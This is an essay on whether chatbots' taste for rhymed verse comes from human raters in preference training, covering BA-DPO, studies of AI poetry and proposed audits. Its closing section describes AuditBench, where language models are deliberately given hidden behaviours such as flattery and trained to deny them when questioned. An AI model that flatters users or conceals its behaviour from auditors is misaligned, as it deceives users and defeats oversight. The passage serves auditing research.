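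Neither fault can be clearly traced to the raters. As with rhyme, we can't tell when the models acquired a preference without comparing them with their base versions. The raters are in some ways an unlikely source of the overconfidence. In the data that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, raters disagreed openly, and developers erased that disagreement by combining the raters' choices into a single label.

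## When a shared taste counts as a bias

If developers kept every rater's choice instead of a single label for each pair, they could see how many raters favour rhyme and which of them favour it most. They still couldn't tell whether the raters overvalue rhyme or whether rhyme makes a poem better. A preference is a bias only if it goes beyond what the feature adds to quality, so someone first has to define quality.

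### Two explanations of the same vote

Ferrara and colleagues prove a theorem about this problem. Their method, BA-DPO, is a version of DPO with an extra term for each rater and for each feature that the developer has declared as a possible source of bias. With one declared feature, the probability that rater k prefers response A to response B is

P = sigmoid(r(A) + θ_k d(A) − r(B) − θ_k d(B))

r(A) is the score that response A deserves, d(A) is 1 if A has the declared feature and 0 if it doesn't, and θ_k (theta) is the amount by which rater k overvalues the feature. If both poems rhyme, or neither does, the bias terms cancel, leaving the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. If only A rhymes and the poems are otherwise equal, the gap is the true value of rhyme plus θ_k.

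Suppose raters choose the rhymed poem 60% of the time, which takes a gap of about 0.4. Rhyme could be worth 0.4 and judged fairly, or it could be worth nothing and overvalued by 0.4 by every rater. Both explanations predict the same 60% vote, as does any other combination of worth and overvaluation that adds up to 0.4. The difference matters to a developer who wants to reward only the true worth of rhyme. The table shows the result for the invented model that starts by rhyming 30% of the time, with β at 0.1.

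| True worth of rhyme | Amount by which every rater overvalues it | Predicted vote for the rhymed poem | Share of poems that rhyme after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 60% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 60% | 76% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 60% | 30% |
| −0.2 | 0.6 | 60% | 5% |

The theorem holds for any number of raters. The predictions do not change if the same amount is added to the score of every response that has the feature and subtracted from every rater's bias term, so no number of votes can show which set of scores and bias terms is right.

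Votes can determine the differences between raters' biases, provided that the raters are linked by pairs they have judged in common. If one rater picks the rhymed poem 70% of the time and another picks it 50% of the time, their bias terms differ by 0.85 in log-odds. But we can't tell from the votes whether the first overvalues rhyme by 0.85, the second undervalues it by 0.85, or both are biased by amounts that differ by 0.85.

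BA-DPO therefore needs a starting point from outside the votes. By default, training begins with every bias term at zero and the model identical to its reference policy. The bias terms learn much faster than the model, so they absorb nearly all of the raters' shared lean while the model barely moves along that feature. The method thus treats the lean as bias because of how training is set up, and nothing in the votes supports that decision. The model also keeps whatever rate of rhyme it had before preference training, including any rhyming habit it picked up from its example answers.

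Developers can instead state a target. A fair target is easy to defend for some features, such as an even split between men's and women's names in invented signatures. Starting from a model that ordinary DPO had biased, Ferrara and colleagues got close to 50%, and they came within seven percentage points of targets of 30% and 70%. They say length and formatting have no such fair value, and the same seems true of rhyme. They call the choice of starting point "a normative decision", meaning it depends on values, not data.

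### What the correction removes

The method works well when researchers have created the bias themselves and so know its size. In the experiment with simulated raters and signed answers, ordinary DPO raised the share of favoured kinds of name from about 50% to between 96% and 99%. BA-DPO kept it between 49% and 61%, removing 81% to 95% of the shift, and a reward model scored the answers about as highly as before. The correction was least complete for the race of the names in the smaller model. On that feature, one group of 20 raters had the opposite preference from the other 40, so their votes partly cancelled out and the shared bias term ended up below the raters' true average.

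Real raters provide a harder test. MultiPref, the public dataset with 227 identified raters, contains 10,461 pairs of answers to ordinary chatbot requests. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowd workers and two "experts", defined as people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject, compared each pair. Zhang and colleagues found that agreement among the raters was weak, at 0.27, where 1 is complete agreement.

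Ferrara and colleagues specified length as the feature and counted an answer as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. The long answer won 73% of the time, a gap of about 1 in log-odds. Ordinary DPO lengthened a small model's answers by 96 tokens and a larger model's by 68. BA-DPO cut both increases by about half.

It is hard to say whether half is too much or too little because, as they acknowledge, a longer answer is sometimes better. They also check whether the model predicts raters' choices better on pairs that differ in length than on other pairs, as it should if it has learned to prefer longer answers. In the small model, this advantage was 13 percentage points after DPO and 2 or less after BA-DPO. But a fair judge could show the same advantage if long answers often deserve to win, since pairs of unequal length would then have clearer winners. The check therefore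 shows that the model no longer shares the raters' preference for length, but not that the preference was a mistake.

The raters favoured Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type) as strongly as they favoured length. Yet DPO raised the share of formatted answers in the small model only from 58% to 62%, within the margin of error. How strongly raters prefer a feature is evidently a poor guide to how much training will change the model.

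BA-DPO also removes only the biases that someone declares. When Ferrara and colleagues declared the gender of the names but not race, the favoured race still appeared 99% of the time. The gender correction also became weaker, removing 28% of the shift instead of 89%, because the model kept choosing names that had both favoured features. Similarly, an older method that penalizes only length cut answers to 138 tokens at its published strength, but the share with Markdown rose to 70%.

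A program can detect rhyme, so a developer could declare it a bias. The developer would also need to declare the other habits that accompany rhyme in chatbots' verse, such as four-line stanzas, regular metre and an uplifting close. Otherwise the model might keep writing tidy, cheerful quatrains without rhyme, or might even keep much of the rhyme. A program can easily count lines and stresses, but "uplifting" is harder to define.

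### Readers who preferred ChatGPT's poems

One possible outside standard is the judgement of ordinary readers who don't know who wrote a text. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared five poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky, with the first five that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote when asked for a short poem in that poet's style.

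In the first experiment, which had 1,634 participants according to Scimex's *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, people did slightly worse than chance at telling AI poems from human ones. In the second, another 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality. Nature Asia reports that people who were told nothing about authorship rated the AI poems more favourably. In the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?*, a poetry professor suggests the reason might simply be taste.

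*ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024) attacks the poems more than the experiments. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, set aside one "imitation" that copied Chaucer and analysed the form of the other 49. All but two were in a simple alternating metre, and 42 were in four-line stanzas. Davis's tables list a rhyme scheme for every one, including the imitations of Walt Whitman and Allen Ginsberg, who are famous for free verse. Davis found almost no original thoughts or phrases in the poems, and some lines made no sense, such as one in a Dickinson imitation whose speaker "felt the world amass".

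Davis also disputes the word "indistinguishable". After seeing the collection, Davis devised a simple rule that counts a poem as ChatGPT's if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet or a set of four-line stanzas rhymed AABB or ABAB. The rule sorts about 88% of the poems correctly. The participants had no fair chance to use it, but it shows that they failed because they didn't know what ChatGPT's verse looked like. Davis thinks a few examples beforehand would have been enough to teach them.

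Most of the participants were much like the raters in Branwen's account. Davis reports that 90% read poetry a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery found that the few with more experience were no better at identifying the author, although that is a different skill from judging a poem. Porter and Machery think people preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they said that a poem didn't "make sense" more often about the human poems than about ChatGPT's.

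The study is evidence of a preference for verse that is easy to follow on first reading, at least over this set of poems. ChatGPT's vocabulary was easier and its poems had no literary allusions, while four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English. The experiment can't isolate a taste for rhyme, because many of the human poems rhyme too, including the five Shakespeare sonnets. Davis also points out that most of the poets didn't aim for mass appeal, and that Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better.

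Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation and says that preferring the "cheery, shallow AI poem may be perfectly reasonable". But he also thinks it close to an objective truth that Whitman's own poem is better than the imitation. On this view, liking a poem is different from judging its quality, and a rater who clicks on a favourite has only shown which poem they like. The participants didn't just say which poems they liked, though. They also rated the AI poems as more meaningful and profound, and if Davis is right, those judgements of quality are mistaken.

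### Trained writers and general readers

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared the judgements of expert and general readers. They hired 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated people recruited through Prolific then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

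| Who judged the quality of the writing | Chose the AI passage when the models had only a prompt | Chose the AI passage after further training on the author's books | Agreement within the group (0 is chance, 1 is complete) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | About 27% | 58% | 0.41, then 0.67 |
| General readers | About 57% | 70% | 0.08, then 0.12 |

The two figures for prompted models come from the paper's odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82. Each ratio is the AI passage's odds of winning divided by the human passage's odds, so the AI passage's odds are the square root of the ratio. The further training used only GPT-4o and 30 of the authors, so the two columns don't compare exactly the same texts.

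These numbers illustrate the theorem if the declared feature is "written by a prompted chatbot". The trained writers' 27% corresponds to a score gap of about −1.0 and the general readers' 57% to a gap of about +0.3, so the groups differ by about 1.3. Whether the general readers overvalue chatbot prose by that amount or the trained writers undervalue it depends on which group sets the standard.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) compared the reasons given by the 28 trained writers and 131 general readers. General readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, and one complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. The writers more often quoted particular lines and discussed the narrator's point of view, the imagery or passages that explained too much. Their explanations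 averaged 126 words, and the general readers' averaged 79.

Training may not explain all of the difference between the writers and the general readers. The writers earned $75 for judging ten pairs on quality, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour, roughly what some of the lower-paid AI raters make. Better pay may have led the writers to read more carefully. They had also just spent time imitating these authors. A fairer test of expertise would give both groups the same pay, time and preparation.

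### The case for popular taste

Most people who ask a chatbot for a poem are not poets, so a developer could reasonably let the general public decide how much to value rhyme. A rater would then be biased only to the extent that their taste differs from the public's. This standard extends LMArena's defence of crowd voting, and the public seems fairly comfortable with machine prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a blind *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

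Blind tests are an imperfect guide to what chatbot users want, however, because users know that a machine wrote the poem. In their second experiment, Porter and Machery told some participants that the poems were by AI and others that they were by people. Those told the poems were by AI rated them lower on 13 qualities, whoever had written them. A developer who relied on the opinions of people who know a poem is by AI might conclude that they want fewer AI poems rather than more rhymed ones.

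That difficulty mostly goes away when a rater compares two machine-written poems, since the label would presumably count equally against both. A harder problem is that a reader may reject a poem only because it didn't make sense on first reading, and might change their mind after a second. Supporters of popular taste can answer that someone who wants verse for a birthday card has no reason to study it. They can also point out that the public isn't hostile to better writing, since further training on an author's books made passages more attractive to both groups. Some improvements therefore don't require choosing between the two groups' tastes.

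### The case for experts

Expert judgement has the advantage of consistency. The trained writers agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, and they often praised or criticized the same line for the same reason. They also noticed faults that the general readers missed. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that clichés helped explain why the trained writers rejected prompted AI passages that a detection program easily recognized as machine-written. After models were trained further on an author's books, their passages had fewer such quirks and the effect disappeared.

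But agreement can also come from having gone to the same schools. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's writers were all between 25 and 35 and lived in the United States, and most came from a handful of writing programmes. Their paper begins with the literary critic Mark McGurl's account of how the advice in such programmes changed from "Show, don't tell" in the 1940s and 1950s to "Find your voice" in the 1960s and 1970s. McGurl thinks these maxims had a large effect on American fiction. A panel of writers from 1950 might have agreed with one another just as much but chosen different passages.

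Reputation affects trained readers too. Davis quotes George Orwell's account of an experiment that the critic I. A. Richards published in 1929, in which students judged 13 poems without knowing who wrote them. Several praised verse by Alfred Noyes, who is now little read, and dismissed a sonnet by John Donne. Orwell remarked that Donne's reputation was at its height at the time, and that most of the students would have revered the poem if they had seen his name.

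The objection is especially strong for rhyme. In Heuser's sample, most English-language verse rhymed for three centuries, but very little postwar verse does. Experts in 1800 would surely have valued rhyme more than experts do now. If today's poets set the standard, part of what critics call the raters' bias towards rhyme may be the difference between the general public's taste and the literary taste of one period.

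The trained writers, however, weren't simply defending human authors. They chose the AI passages 58% of the time once the models had trained on the authors' books, although as professional writers they had reason to hope for the opposite. They didn't know who had written each passage, so their preferences must have changed in response to something in the writing. Their standard may still be temporary or incomplete. When 21 of the writers learned afterwards that they had sometimes preferred AI writing, many lost confidence in their judgement, and one worried about having looked "primarily for just readability".

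This group provides little evidence about poetry anyway, since only one of the 28 was studying it and the passages were all prose. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of choices by raters known to be unbiased could settle the level of bias, which ordinary votes leave open. It may be possible to find such raters when the bias concerns names in signatures, but calling a panel of poets unbiased about poetry would assume that their shared taste isn't a bias.

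### The case for several standards

A developer could also choose not to favour one group of readers. Marco and colleagues sorted readers of short fiction into two broad profiles, and they argue that a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. In the datasets they examined, business students preferred AI texts in 58% of comparisons, while one panel of literary experts did so in 2%. Most of that difference may come from the texts, because the students compared film synopses by ordinary writers and a small model, while the experts compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. Still, the two profiles largely divided readers by expertise.

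*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of Spanish microfiction, also found that literary experts and enthusiastic readers judged the same kind of text differently, and it proposes combining their judgements. Averaging them would bring back the original problem, since how much rhyme counts would depend on the weights chosen. If the judgements were kept separate, a developer could tune a model to treat a request for greeting-card verse differently from a request for a poem to submit to a magazine.

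When a user asks a chatbot simply for "a poem", whatever it writes will favour some readers' taste, but it need not favour the same taste every time. If 60% of readers prefer rhyme, a model could rhyme in about 60% of its poems and follow any instructions the user gives. Ordinary tuning doesn't produce this result, so developers would have to train for that proportion deliberately.

Another objection is that someone still has to decide which groups count. One partial test is whether raters make the same choices when asked again, since a group whose members can't do so has no standard to represent. The general readers' low agreement with one another doesn't show that they would fail this test. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute it to diverse tastes, and only a retest of the same people could show whether they were guessing. Beyond that, the decision remains a matter of values, though a developer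 could at least publish which groups it chose and how much weight it gave each.

Developers would also need to record disagreement much more fully. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) keeps the share of MultiPref raters who preferred each answer instead of naming a winner, but MultiPref has only four raters per pair. If readers prefer one poem to another by 60 to 40, four raters chosen at random will all agree about 16% of the time, and in about one in six of those cases they will have picked the less popular poem.

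## Audits that could trace a style to its raters

An auditor can find out whose taste a model has learned without deciding whose taste ought to count. Raters' votes show how often they chose rhyme, though not whether they overvalue it. A developer's saved models and records could then show whether that preference carried over into the finished chatbot. Nobody appears to have published such an audit for any stylistic habit. A convincing one would need six tests, because any single test can wrongly suggest that raters caused a habit or that they didn't.

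### Find the stage at which the habit appears

The auditor first needs three saved copies of one model, called checkpoints: the base model, the model after supervised tuning, and the model after feedback training. All three write poems from identical prompts, and a program counts how many rhyme. A base model continues an instruction instead of following it, so the fairest prompts are text that all three can continue, such as a title and the opening lines of a modern poem. The two tuned copies should also answer ordinary requests for poems, since that is how users encounter the rhyming. Fifty subjects with 20 poems each would give 1,000 poems per checkpoint. Poems on one subject resemble each other, so adding subjects improves the estimate more than adding poems on the same subjects.

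Suppose the base model rhymes 10% of the time, the supervised copy 30% and the final model 76%. Supervised tuning added 20 percentage points and feedback training added 46. In log-odds, the scale that the tuning formula uses, the contributions are closer, at 1.35 and 2.0. Multiplying feedback training's 2.0 by β gives the score gap that would have produced it. If β was 0.2, the gap is 0.4, which corresponds to raters choosing the rhymed poem 60% of the time. The auditor can check that prediction against the raters' actual choices.

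A jump during feedback training points to raters only if human choices drove that stage, and an AI judge may have supplied many of the labels. As a control, the developer could repeat the stage with every recorded choice replaced by a coin flip. In the ideal case, every score gap would be zero and the model would keep rhyming 30% of the time. If the rate still rose, the training procedure would be responsible.

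A jump during supervised tuning can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that the raters weren't responsible. At OpenAI, the contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers had also written most of its examples, so an auditor has to know who wrote the example answers. Where a company merges several specialist models into one, there may be no simple sequence of three checkpoints, and the auditor would have to test each specialist.

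### Write poems that differ in little except rhyme

The next two tests need pairs of equally good poems, one rhymed and one not. Forty skilled writers could produce them, half of whom publish mainly in rhyme and half in free verse. Each writer would receive 15 briefs that fix a poem's subject, speaker, main images and length. For each brief, the writer would set out the content in plain prose, then turn it into a rhymed poem and a free-verse poem, so that neither poem is a revision of the other. The auditor would toss a coin to decide which poem comes first.

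This gives 600 pairs. A panel of readers who like both kinds of verse then scores the poems for quality from 1 to 5. No panel member sees both poems from a pair, so nobody can guess that the study is about rhyme. The auditor keeps the 400 pairs in which the two poems' average scores are closest.

The poems in a pair chosen this way may still differ in quality, because the panel's scores contain errors. Suppose the rhymed poems are worse by 0.3 points on average, the true gap typically varies by 0.5 from pair to pair, and the panel's error in measuring a gap is also about 0.5. Among pairs that the panel scores as equal, the rhymed poem will still be worse by 0.15 on average. A second panel should therefore score the chosen pairs, and the auditor should report any remaining gap.

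Free verse lacks regular metre as well as rhyme, so people who prefer the rhymed poem may only be enjoying its metre. A third version of each poem in blank verse, which has metre but no rhyme, would separate the two. Comparing it with the rhymed version measures the effect of rhyme, and comparing it with the free verse version measures the effect of metre.

If each of the 400 pairs gets one verdict, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/400), or about five percentage points. That is enough to distinguish a 60% preference from an even split, but if the true preference were 55%, the study would detect it only about half the time. Pairs by the same writer also tend to resemble each other, so with ten pairs per writer and a correlation of 0.05 among them, the margin grows to about six points.

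An audit would usually miss a 52% preference for rhyme, but with β at 0.1, that preference would raise the invented model's rate of rhyming from 30% to 49%. Reducing the margin of error to two percentage points would require about 2,400 pairs.

The hardest problem is that changing a poem's rhymes changes much else. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in ordinary text rewritten by a language model. When GPT-4o turned a negative response into a positive one, it also fixed typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite would measure the effect of both changes. When they had responses rewritten a second time to restore the original sentiment, the scores did not return to their starting values, which showed that the rewriting had changed more than sentiment. They therefore compared the first rewrite with the second, so that changes common to both would cancel.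 *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* later built its matched pairs this way.

The correction assumes that the accidental changes are the same whichever way the model rewrites, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature being studied. The first assumption looks doubtful for verse. Adding rhyme to a poem can force the writer to invert word order or pad a line, but removing it doesn't. The accidental changes would then always favour the unrhymed poem, so they would not cancel.

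Human writers face the same difficulty, so the auditor needs a second set of pairs in which the flaws are in the unrhymed versions. A writer could take a finished rhymed poem and swap a few end words for near-synonyms that don't rhyme, such as "dark" for "night". This changes very little text, but the result may read like a failed attempt at rhyme. If judges prefer the rhymed poem in both sets, neither strained writing in the rhymed versions nor broken rhymes in the unrhymed ones can explain the preference. If they prefer it only in the second set, they may just be reacting to the broken rhymes.

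### Score the pairs with the reward model

The auditor now runs the 400 pairs through the reward model used to train the chatbot. If the developers used DPO, there is no separate reward model, but the auditor can compute an equivalent score from the checkpoints before and after DPO. The matched-pair studies of padding and jargon reported the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature scored higher. The auditor also needs to report the average score gap, because a reward model that scored every rhymed poem 0.05 higher would favour rhyme in 100% of pairs while predicting that raters would choose it only 51% of the time.

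A reward model's preference for rhyme may come from the language model it was built on rather than from its raters. Training a second reward model on the same raters' choices, but from a different base model, would show how much of the preference comes from those choices. The auditor should also score pairs of rhyming poems written to the same brief, to learn how much scores vary when rhyme stays the same.

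An audit based on scores can also wrongly clear the raters. If rhyming made some poems clumsier in ways that the panel missed, the reward model might score them lower for that and appear not to favour rhyme. This is a good reason to score the second set of pairs too. Reber and colleagues also point out that adding a feature can have a different effect from removing it, so the auditor should report results separately for pairs made by adding the feature and pairs made by removing it.

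### Show the same pairs to raters and poets

The auditor then recruits the original raters if the developer can still reach them, new raters from the same vendors, and poets who didn't serve on the panel. If each group has 40 people and each person judges 50 pairs of poems, every pair gets five verdicts per group. The judges don't know who wrote the poems, and the pairs are mixed with other writing tasks to hide the study's purpose. Half of the new raters follow the original raters' instructions, and the other half choose the poem they think is better. A difference between the halves would mean that the instructions, and not only the raters' taste, affected the choices.

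Each person should also judge some pairs twice. Ghafouri and colleagues list the data needed for each consistency check: the same item in two sessions, equivalent items in different wording, and items in random order. They accept that checking everything would be expensive, but think even a small set of repeated items would help. Repeating ten pairs per person two weeks later, with the poems in reverse order, would add a fifth to the work.

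The table shows how the auditor might read four possible results.

| Raters who chose the rhymed poem | Poets who chose it | Reward model's prediction for raters | Most natural explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 60% | Training copied a taste that poets don't share |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | The taste is widespread, or the panel undervalued rhyme |
| 52% | 50% | 75% | The reward model exaggerated a slight lean |
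| 50% | 50% | 50% | The habit came from elsewhere, such as the example answers |

The first row would be the strongest evidence against the raters, provided they repeated most of their choices. The margin of error on the difference between two groups is about seven points, wider than on either group alone, so 60% against 50% would count as a real difference but 55% against 50% would not. The poets' 50% also depends on who sat on the panel. If the panel and the poets share a taste, the method partly produces that result, and the study shows only that raters differ from people with that taste.

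*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest existing comparison of experts with ordinary raters, though it doesn't involve poetry. It examined 10,000 comparisons from MultiPref, where both groups had judged the same answers. In every 100 comparisons, the more verbose answer won about 37 more times than it lost among ordinary raters, and 30 to 32 more times among experts. For structured formatting, the margin was 25 or 26 among ordinary raters and 22 or 23 among experts. Poets might likewise share ordinary raters' preference for rhyme, but less strongly.

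This test could be misleading because tastes may have changed since 2022. New raters have probably read plenty of chatbot verse and might reject rhyme for that reason, which would lead auditors to conclude wrongly that the 2022 raters didn't favour it. Even the original raters might choose differently now. The choices they made at the time are better evidence, if the developer kept them.

### Estimate each rater's lean, then retrain without some raters

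For this test the auditor needs the original preference data, with a code for the rater who made each choice. Only mixed pairs, in which exactly one poem rhymes, are useful, and their number depends on how often the model that wrote the poems used rhyme. If it rhymed 30% of the time, about 42% of pairs would be mixed. If it already rhymed 95% of the time, fewer than 10% would be. If the data contains no mixed pairs, the raters never had a chance to choose rhyme over free verse, so the habit can't have come directly from such choices.

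Fifty mixed pairs would give a margin of error of about 14 points on one rater's preference, so the auditor should estimate all the raters' preferences together. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) did this for Community Alignment, a dataset that identifies its raters. Its model assumes that individual preferences follow a bell curve, centred on the average preference, with a width that shows how much people differ. Raters disagreed most about lists. Most preferred them to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% leaned the other way.

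Ferrara and colleagues tested this kind of estimate on 60 simulated raters whose biases they had set. Their method gives each rater a separate bias term, and its estimates had correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true biases. In the smaller model, the estimates predicted held-out votes as accurately as the true biases did. A version with one bias term for all raters did no better than chance for those who leaned against the majority. Some people remain hard to measure, because a rater who always chose the rhymed poem would get an infinite estimate.

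Next, the developer trains the model again without the quarter of raters who most favour rhyme. Suppose those raters choose the rhymed poem 75% of the time and the others 55%, for an overall average of 60%. With β at 0.1, the invented model would rhyme 96% of the time if trained on all the raters and 76% if trained without that quarter. The developer also needs to train a version without a random quarter of raters, because removing any data can change a model. If rhyming drops much more in the first version than in the second, that would be strong evidence that particular raters caused part of the habit.

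Some raters will appear to be among those who favour a style most strongly just by chance. The auditor should choose which raters to remove using half of each person's choices, then measure their preference on the other half. Otherwise, the removed group will look more extreme than it is.

This test would miss a taste that all the raters share. If every rater chose the rhymed poem in 60% of mixed pairs, leaving out any quarter of the raters would change nothing, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the raters didn't matter. To detect a shared taste, the auditor can reverse enough choices that the rhymed poem wins exactly half of those pairs, then retrain the model.

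Movva and colleagues did something similar with safety. Visitors to LMArena's site tended to vote against answers that refused a request, even when the request was harmful. The researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 comparisons where this pattern was strongest and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a standard set of safety comparisons was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for the model trained on the original votes and 25% for guessing. Its accuracy on other subjects hardly changed. They didn't use the new reward model to train a chatbot, which an audit of rhyme would have to do.

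### Search the choices for features nobody suspected

The tests so far cover only features the auditor already suspects. Raters may have rewarded something else that happens to accompany rhyme, such as an uplifting last line. Three published tools search preference data for unsuspected features like this.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, try to summarize a dataset of raters' choices as a short list of rules. A language model is given one pair of answers at a time and proposes rules, such as "select the more polite output", that would explain the rater's choice. A program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to the data, marking which answer the rule favours or that it isn't relevant. The tool discards rules that don't help to predict the raters' choices and ranks the rest by correct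 predictions minus wrong ones.

The researchers tested the method on invented preferences, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The rules it produced often closely matched the ones they had used. They also reversed every choice in a set of human comparisons, to see whether the tool could describe preferences opposite to a chatbot's own. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without the tool's rules and 66% with them. GPT-3.5 did no better than chance with the same rules, so a weak model's own preferences can spoil the analysis.

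By default, the tool drops any rule relevant to less than 10% of the data. In a general collection where poems make up 1% of the prompts, it would discard "prefer the poem that rhymes" no matter how reliably that rule predicted the choices. An auditor interested in poetry would have to run the tool on the poems alone.

*Feedback Forensics* builds on the same work but usually starts from a fixed list of traits. A language model decides which of two answers shows a trait more, and the tool checks how often that answer won. Its main measure, strength, is roughly the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the number of comparisons. In 10,000 of LMArena's comparisons, strength was 0.17 for structured formatting, 0.16 for verbosity, 0.10 for confident statements and −0.05 for admitting limits or uncertainty.

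These preferences depended on the task. Voters rewarded verbosity in songwriting (0.20) and slightly penalised it in professional emails (−0.03). An auditor who measures preferences on general requests may therefore learn little about preferences in verse. Songwriting is the category nearest to poetry, but the published comparison of tasks doesn't include rhyme. The language model that labels the traits could also introduce its own biases. The researchers found that its labels agreed strongly with human judgements, but those judgements came from one of the researchers.

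The tool can also compare two models. LMArena had released responses from the version of Llama 4 Maverick that competed on its site, and the researchers had the public version answer the same prompts. On nearly every prompt, the competing version was more verbose and enthusiastic and used more bold or italic type. Outsiders can therefore describe how a version differs from another even after the developer withdraws it, though they can't tell which step in training caused the difference.

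The method in *What's In My Human Feedback?* works without a preset list of traits. It converts the two answers in each comparison into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent what a text says, and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each difference from about four features out of a set of 32. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature. The researchers check each description against 300 other pairs and keep it only if it fits. A regression estimates how much each feature raises an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

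This method separates what raters preferred from which preferences the data could reveal. If both answers in every pair rhyme, no feature for rhyme will emerge, however strongly the raters feel about it. The researchers call features that vary within pairs "measurable preferences" and features that predict the winner "expressed preferences". An auditor can find measurable preferences without looking at the raters' choices.

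Across seven datasets, the features achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. They also showed that preferences conflicted between datasets. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points in one dataset from Anthropic. In PRISM, which concentrates on contentious subjects, stating definite opinions lowered it by 8 points. Jokes helped on Reddit and LMArena and hurt elsewhere. A developer who mixes such datasets might weaken or strengthen a preference without noticing. On five datasets, Movva and colleagues found that 43 of their 50 leading features reliably predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 rules from *Inverse Constitutional AI*.

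Their method may still miss rhyme. Embeddings mostly represent meaning, so two poems with the same content could have very similar embeddings even if only one rhymes. The auditor can count rhymes with a program, add the count to the regression, and see whether it predicts choices after controlling for the other features.

A feature that the search finds and that also becomes more common during feedback training would point to the raters' choices, but not necessarily to their taste. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize the subject. Similarly, raters might reject free verse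 because the examples they saw were obscure, and the model would learn to avoid free verse.

### Compare the model's certainty with readers' disagreement

The last test compares the model's judgement of writing with that of readers. The model judges each pair of poems many times and in both orders. The auditor then averages the squared difference between the model's probability of preferring a poem and the share of readers who prefer it.

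With few readers per pair, even an accurate model would appear to make large errors. Suppose readers are evenly divided over a pair and the model correctly predicts 50%. With three readers, the observed share can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and the average squared error would be 0.083. With 100 readers it would be 0.0025. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* had three judgements per pair and compared reward models only with the majority. That was enough to measure the models' preferences but could not have shown overconfidence. An auditor who can't afford 100 readers can subtract the expected sampling error, estimated for each pair as s(1 − s)/(n − 1), where s is the observed share and n is the number of readers.

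To find out whether raters are responsible for a model's preference, the auditor compares how they split with how general readers split. Suppose readers split 55 to 45 over a pair of texts and the model chooses the majority's favourite 95% of the time. If 95% of the original raters also chose it, the model has probably copied a consensus that exists only among raters. If the raters also split 55 to 45, the model's stronger preference arose later, perhaps when the developer reduced their votes to a single label.

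Agreement among raters could mislead, because their instructions may have told them which qualities to reward. The model might also recognise a published poem and judge it by its reputation, which is another reason to commission new poems. The same commissioned pairs would work for this test, but 100 readers for each of 400 pairs means 40,000 verdicts. Starting with 50 pairs would be more realistic, as long as the auditor picked them before seeing any votes.

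### Try the audit on a model with a planted habit

An auditor who attributes a chatbot's style to its raters may be wrong, and with a commercial chatbot there is no known answer to check against. Researchers can test auditing methods on models they have built with known faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) does this for behaviours that a model conceals. It uses some techniques from Anthropic's 2025 study of auditing for hidden objectives, including training a model on documents that describe the behaviour it should adopt.

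Researchers planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, in each of 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Half of the copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents about it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each copy not to admit the behaviour when asked. An AI agent audited each copy by questioning it and then making ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A guess counted as a success if it matched.

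| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Many prompts for raw text completion, written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded on more than 80% of the models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared on the hardest models trained on example conversations. A high score on one kind of planted fault is therefore weak evidence that the method will find another kind. The agent easily spotted flattery, which appeared in ordinary replies, and a habit of rhyming would be even easier.

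All 56 models in the benchmark had a behaviour to find, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in an ordinary model. The agent also only had to name the behaviour, not trace it to its source, which is the question in a dispute over raters.

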